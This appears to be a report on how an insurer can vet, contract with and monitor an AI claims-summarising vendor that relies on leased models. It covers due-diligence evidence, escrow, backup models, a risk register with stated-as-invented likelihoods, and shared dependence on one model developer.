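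A service that is easy to copy may also be easy to replace. Suppose the insurer pays for a tool that uses a short prompt and a leased model to rewrite letters in plain English. A competitor could copy it in a week. If that put the vendor out of business, the insurer could buy the copy instead, so the tool belongs in the bottom tier.

A service is worrying when competitors can copy it easily but the customer cannot easily leave it. The claims reader belongs in the top tier because its summaries and sorting are fairly easy to copy, but a replacement could take months to install. A fraud-detection vendor whose product relies on records from 30 insurers might be just as hard to leave, but its advantage comes from those records, which a competitor could not get by querying the product. The insurer can examine that vendor's finances and security as usual and ask it fewer questions about copying.

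The proposed US guidance could lead a large company to put such a service in too low a tier. Morrison Foerster explains that a relationship would be "higher-risk" if its disruption could cause a non-trivial legal violation or materially harm the bank's financial condition. Suppose an insurer that pays $7.5 billion a year in claims (2.5 million claims averaging $3,000 each) used the same test. Losing the claims reader for six months would cost it about $5 million, less than 0.1% of its annual claims payments. The service would probably count as higher-risk only if the delays broke a law, such as one that sets a deadline for settling claims.

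### Ten questions and the evidence for each

The claims reader could truthfully answer "yes" to "Do you protect your model?" without telling the insurer anything useful. The insurer can check the answer to each question below by examining evidence.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which models produce our answers, and what did you build them from? | A list of exact versions, with the developer's invoices and, for open-weight models, a checksum that identifies the file |
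| Which companies receive our claims? | A diagram of the data's route that matches the invoices and the router's settings |
| What gives you the right to use each model this way? | The licence or terms, and any written permission to train on outputs |
| Who may keep, sell or train on our files and the answers? | Retention settings, and the contracts with the host and router |
| What could a user extract from the service? | A tester's report on attempts to get the prompt and past claims through an ordinary login |
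| Would you notice someone harvesting answers? | The alert from a surprise drill |
| Can you trace each request to a login? | One day's log, reconciled with the developer's bill |
| Has a developer or host warned, limited or suspended you? | Copies of the notices |
| How long could you operate if your price fell by 30%? | Cash balance, cost per claim and loan conditions |
| What happens if your main model stops tomorrow? | The dated results of a switch to another model |

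The insurer can run the surprise drill itself. It gives one adjuster 300 invented claims to submit in a day, 12 times the usual number, and times how long the claims reader takes to call. The drill costs $300, at $1 a claim. The insurer should warn one senior person at the claims reader beforehand, so that nobody suspends a real adjuster or reports the traffic to the developer.

The provider of the claims reader may have good reasons to withhold some evidence. A full test report would show a dishonest employee of the insurer how to copy the service, so the insurer might read it under supervision instead of keeping a copy. The provider's contract with the developer may also be confidential. In such cases, the Federal Reserve and other bank regulators advise a bank to document what it could not find out, then seek other information, add controls or choose another supplier.

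An answer of "no known incidents" is weak evidence without the logs, because a provider that does not track logins could honestly give that answer even after someone had copied its whole service.

### Contract clauses

Most supplier contracts require notice of a security breach, but that may not cover copying, because a competitor who signs in with a trial account and saves the answers has not broken into anything. The contract therefore needs a separate definition of copying, such as "use of the service, its outputs or its credentials to train or reconstruct a model without permission". The claims reader could promise to report any suspected case within 72 hours. The suspect might be another insurer that uses the service, so the notice should describe what was taken without having to name who took it.

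The insurer also needs to know when the service changes. The 2023 guidance suggests notice of significant operational changes and new subcontractors. The claims reader would therefore give 30 days' notice before changing the model, host or router, and same-day notice if it has to switch in an emergency. It should also pass on any warning from a developer within a day, since a suspension could follow.

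The guidance also suggests settling whether a supplier may "resell, assign, or permit access to customer data". The insurer should ban this for prompts, answers and adjusters' corrections as well as customer data, and require the claims reader to impose the same ban on every host and router. A ban will not stop a dishonest router, but it gives the claims reader a reason to choose routers carefully, and gives the insurer a legal claim against the claims reader if it doesn't.

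In escrow, an independent company holds a copy of something and releases it if an agreed event occurs. The regulators mention it as a way to get source code if a software supplier becomes insolvent. Code alone would be of little use for the claims reader, so the deposit should also contain the system prompt, the classifier's weights, the several thousand sorted claims used to train it, a set of test claims and instructions for running everything. The deposit should contain only data the insurer may lawfully receive, since the other three insurers' past claims are not its property.

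The deposit cannot include the leased frontier model, so the insurer would need either its own account with a developer or an open-weight model it could run. The insurer should rebuild the service from the deposit once a year to check that nothing is missing. The deposit is another copy that someone could steal, so the escrow company should hold it encrypted.

The insurer could release the deposit in cases other than bankruptcy, such as when a buyer closes the product or service is interrupted for more than ten working days. Help with the move is useful if the claims reader is still in business, and the contract could guarantee six months of service at the current price during that time. If the company has run out of money, there may be nobody left to help, so a monthly export of the insurer's corrections and categories would be more useful than a promise of help.

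The claims reader will want its own clause forbidding the insurer from using the summaries to train a replacement. This ban is reasonable while the service is running. The insurer could agree on condition that the ban ends if the claims reader closes, but the insurer would still have to follow the model developer's restrictions on outputs.

The claims reader cannot guarantee access to a particular model, because the developer may suspend it. If the claims reader has another model ready, it can promise to restore the service with that model within two working days.

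### Monitoring

Some of these facts can change soon after the contract is signed. In the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), four US industry groups call for a shift from pre-signing checks towards real-time monitoring, which suits a service whose model or host can change in a day. The groups also want to limit banks' duty to supervise "Nth-party" suppliers (their suppliers' suppliers). That is understandable for banks with thousands of suppliers, but a blanket limit could exclude the model developer from supervision, even though it is the company most able to interrupt the claims reader's service.

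The insurer can follow a few signs without supervising the developer directly.

| Sign | Where to find it | What the insurer does |
|---|---|---|
| The claims reader has less than 12 months' cash | Its quarterly figures | Updates the exit plan and takes a full export |
| It has less than six months' cash | Its quarterly figures | Starts moving to a replacement |
| A rival offers the same service for 30% less | Quotes from other vendors | Asks how the claims reader would respond |
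| The developer raises prices or retires a model | The developer's public notices | Asks for test results on the second model |
| A government bans or sanctions a developer | Official notices | Checks the inventory the same day |
| Summaries change in style or accuracy | A monthly run of 200 old claims | Asks which model and host produced them |

The cash limits are based on how long the insurer would need to switch providers. If installing a replacement could take six months, the insurer must start while the claims reader still has enough cash to pay its staff for six months. The warning at 12 months of cash gives the insurer time to choose the replacement.

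The monthly test can detect only large changes, such as a rise from the usual six faulty summaries to 20. It is still worth running because it costs $200 and does not rely on information the claims reader provides about itself.

### A second model and a way out

A backup model is useful only if it keeps running when the main model stops. An account suspension that stopped the main model would also stop a smaller model from the same developer. If models from two developers were bought through one router, a router failure could stop both. The claims reader therefore needs a backup model from a different developer, accessed through a different company.

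Its engineers would adapt the prompt, run 1,500 old claims through both models and have adjusters check the results without knowing which model wrote them. Each insurer would approve the second model in advance, because approval during an outage could take longer than the technical switch. The claims reader would then send 5% of live claims to the second model, or about 500 of this insurer's claims a day, to find out quickly if an update had broken the second model. Twice a year, the claims reader would run the whole service on the second model for a day.

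The claims reader might instead run an open-weight model on its own servers. No developer could suspend the model, but the claims reader would need enough hardware to handle every claim at short notice and would have to confirm that no ban covered the model's origin.

None of this helps if the claims reader itself closes, because the insurer would then need another provider or a way to do the work in-house. Each year, the insurer could ask a rival provider to process 1,000 old claims with names and addresses removed, and keep a written estimate of how long a full move would take. It would then know whether its six-month figure was realistic.

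### The insurer's risk register

A risk register lists what could go wrong, how likely each event is and what it would cost. The insurer can rank the risks by expected yearly loss, which is the likelihood multiplied by the loss. All the likelihoods below are invented, as are the losses from leaked files, extracted claims and a rival's copy.

The other losses use the earlier figure of $42,000 for each working day without summaries. Without a second model, the claims reader would need 30 working days to replace a suspended model and ten to replace a banned one, since a ban would probably come with some notice. With a second model, it would need two days after a suspension and one after a ban.

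| Event | Chance per year | Loss | Expected yearly loss | Expected loss with a second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer suspends the claims reader | 10% | $1.26 million | $126,000 | $8,400 |
| The claims reader closes | 2% | $5 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| A router or developer passes on claims files | 3% | $2 million | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| A competitor extracts past claims | 3% | $1 million | $30,000 | $30,000 |
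| A government bans the model | 5% | $420,000 | $21,000 | $2,100 |
| A rival sells a copy to other insurers | 20% | $100,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | | | $357,000 | $240,500 |

Once the second model is ready, a suspension falls from first to fifth place in the register, and the claims reader's closure becomes the top risk. The assumed chance of a leak rises from 3% to 4% because another company now receives some of the insurer's files. After paying for a second model, the insurer should therefore focus mainly on the claims reader's finances and the route the insurer's files take.

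The most likely event, a rival selling a copy, initially ranks last because the service would continue. If the copy eventually forced the claims reader to close, the loss would belong in the second row. A cheaper second model might make that less likely, but the table doesn't include this benefit.

Suppose a second model takes a quarter of an engineer's time, at $50,000 a year, plus four test runs of 1,500 claims at $0.30 per claim, or $1,800 in all. The total cost of $51,800 is less than half of the $116,500 by which the second model reduces this insurer's expected losses. Split among the claims reader's four insurers, the cost is about $13,000 each.

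The answer depends heavily on the chance of a suspension, which nobody outside the developers can estimate well. If that chance were 2% instead of 10%, the second model would save this insurer only about $22,000 a year, which would justify paying a quarter of the model's cost but not all of it.

Expected losses can also make a rare, large loss look small. The table lists the claims reader's closure at $100,000 a year, but the insurer would lose nothing in most years and $5 million in the year of the closure. An insurer that could not easily absorb $5 million should rank the closure first from the start.

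### Customers with little bargaining power

This insurer provides a quarter of the claims reader's revenue, so it can ask for most of these terms. An insurer with 50,000 claims a year would bring in only $50,000, and the claims reader might reasonably refuse to negotiate a special contract. The claims reader is in the same position as that smaller insurer when it deals with its model developer.

Small banks already face this problem. *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026) reports that small-bank executives want regulatory standards for the added risk from AI vendors. In *Bulletin 2025-39* (2025), the OCC asked community banks about their difficulties with contract terms and due diligence. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports that regulators have found that the companies running banks' central systems sometimes provide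 little transparency and can disrupt due diligence.

Small customers can question a supplier as a group. The 2023 guidance already allows for joint negotiation and shared checks, and the proposed version mentions consortiums and standard-setting organisations. Forvis Mazars' *FinReg Focus* describes an early plan for a shared standards body for banks' suppliers, which could save a supplier from answering the same questions for every bank. A similar body for insurers could run one extraction test on the claims reader and share the result. Each insurer would still have to judge what an interruption would cost it.

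Without the claims reader's agreement, a small insurer can also keep its own copy of every summary and correction, run old claims through the service each month, and ask a rival service for a quote. If it can get only one contract term, it should probably choose notice of suspensions and model changes, since giving notice is almost no burden to the claims reader and gives the insurer time to use its other preparations.

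### When many suppliers share one developer

A customer that examines each supplier separately can miss a risk the suppliers share. Suppose the insurer has four AI suppliers, and each has a 5% chance of losing its model in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that all four lose their models in the same year is 0.05⁴, or about 1 in 160,000. If all four lease from one developer and the only cause is a government order against it, the chance is 5%, or 1 in 20. Export controls made Claude Fable 5 unavailable in this way in June 2026.

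The OCC counts AI among the essential services that banks buy, and says that continued consolidation among suppliers of these services can reduce competitive pressure. The Consumer Bankers Association describes banks' reliance on a small number of large technology companies as structural. Questionnaires and better contracts would not change how many developers can supply a frontier model.

A second model would help less than the register suggests if a developer's failure affected all its customers. If thousands of providers switched to the same two alternative developers at once, those developers might not have enough computing power for everyone. The claims reader's provider could pay to reserve capacity, which would raise the cost of its second model, or run an open-weight model on hardware it controls.

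Only governments can supervise a developer on behalf of all its indirect customers. Under DORA, European supervisors can designate a technology supplier as critical to the financial system and oversee it directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Supervisors could therefore examine the cloud platform that hosts the claims reader's model more easily than the company that trained it.

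The insurer can still count how many of its suppliers depend on each developer, and ask some of them to choose different second models. It should also keep enough people who can work without any of these models. The classifier runs on the claims reader's own servers, so it could continue to sort claims by urgency if every leased model stopped. If 1,000 of the day's 10,000 files were urgent, reading them without summaries would take about 83 extra hours, or 12 to 13 minutes for each of the insurer's 400 adjusters.
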